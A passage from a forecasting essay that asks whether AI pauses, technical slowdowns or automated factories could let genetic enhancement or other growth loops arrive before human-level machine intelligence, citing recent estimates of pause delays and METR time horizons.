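| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | – |

The figures come from Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day pledge inadequate and wants companies to stop altogether.

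None of these delays is nearly long enough to change the order. If human-level machine intelligence would otherwise arrive in 2032, it would have to be delayed by 33 years for laboratory breeding or adult enhancement to come first. That is almost a hundred times the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculate for a 60-day wait. Molecular manufacturing would need a delay of about 23 years and a population boom about 18. Catch-up growth would need only three, but it would still be a spurt. With the later arrival date of 2047, the delay needed falls to 18 years for breeding or enhancement and 8 for molecular manufacturing.

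Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years. An agreement that lasted three decades could let a feedback loop other than AI come first, but it would have to hold while chips became cheaper and more people learned to train models. Governments that cautious about AI might also be cautious about redesigning children, which most countries with a policy on the subject already prohibit.

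Existing models would still be available during a halt to new ones. Firms could spend years learning to use AI that already does two fifths of freelance projects, and geneticists and engineers would use it too. Growth might rise somewhat during the halt, but AI would still be responsible for much of the increase.

### Technical barriers and automated factories

AI could also run into an unexpected technical limit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and warns that the speedup may not extend to other fields. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies use much of their computing power for the kind of training that drove the recent gains. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI research could still run short of computing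 power for experiments. The doubled pace at Anthropic rules out only the strongest version of that concern.

A moderate slowdown in AI progress would not let another loop come first. If the doubling time of METR's horizons went back to seven months, METR's earlier estimate, models would reach a horizon of one working year in 2030 instead of 2028. Starting from the 12 minutes implied by Naam's comparison, they would reach it at 80% reliability in about 2034. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than in the forecasts, so the true date could be later. A machine that can do a year-long software project might still be unable to do physical work such as repairing a roof. Even so, AI progress would have to almost stop for decades for genetics to come first.

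Automated industry is the most plausible way for growth to pass 9% before human-level machine intelligence, and it would not require any such stall, but it depends on AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, if converted, could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year, though shortages of precision gears and sensors would limit production at first. If robots learned factory and building work several years before machines could match nurses, teachers or judges, the economy might be doubling every few years while people still did many jobs better than machines.
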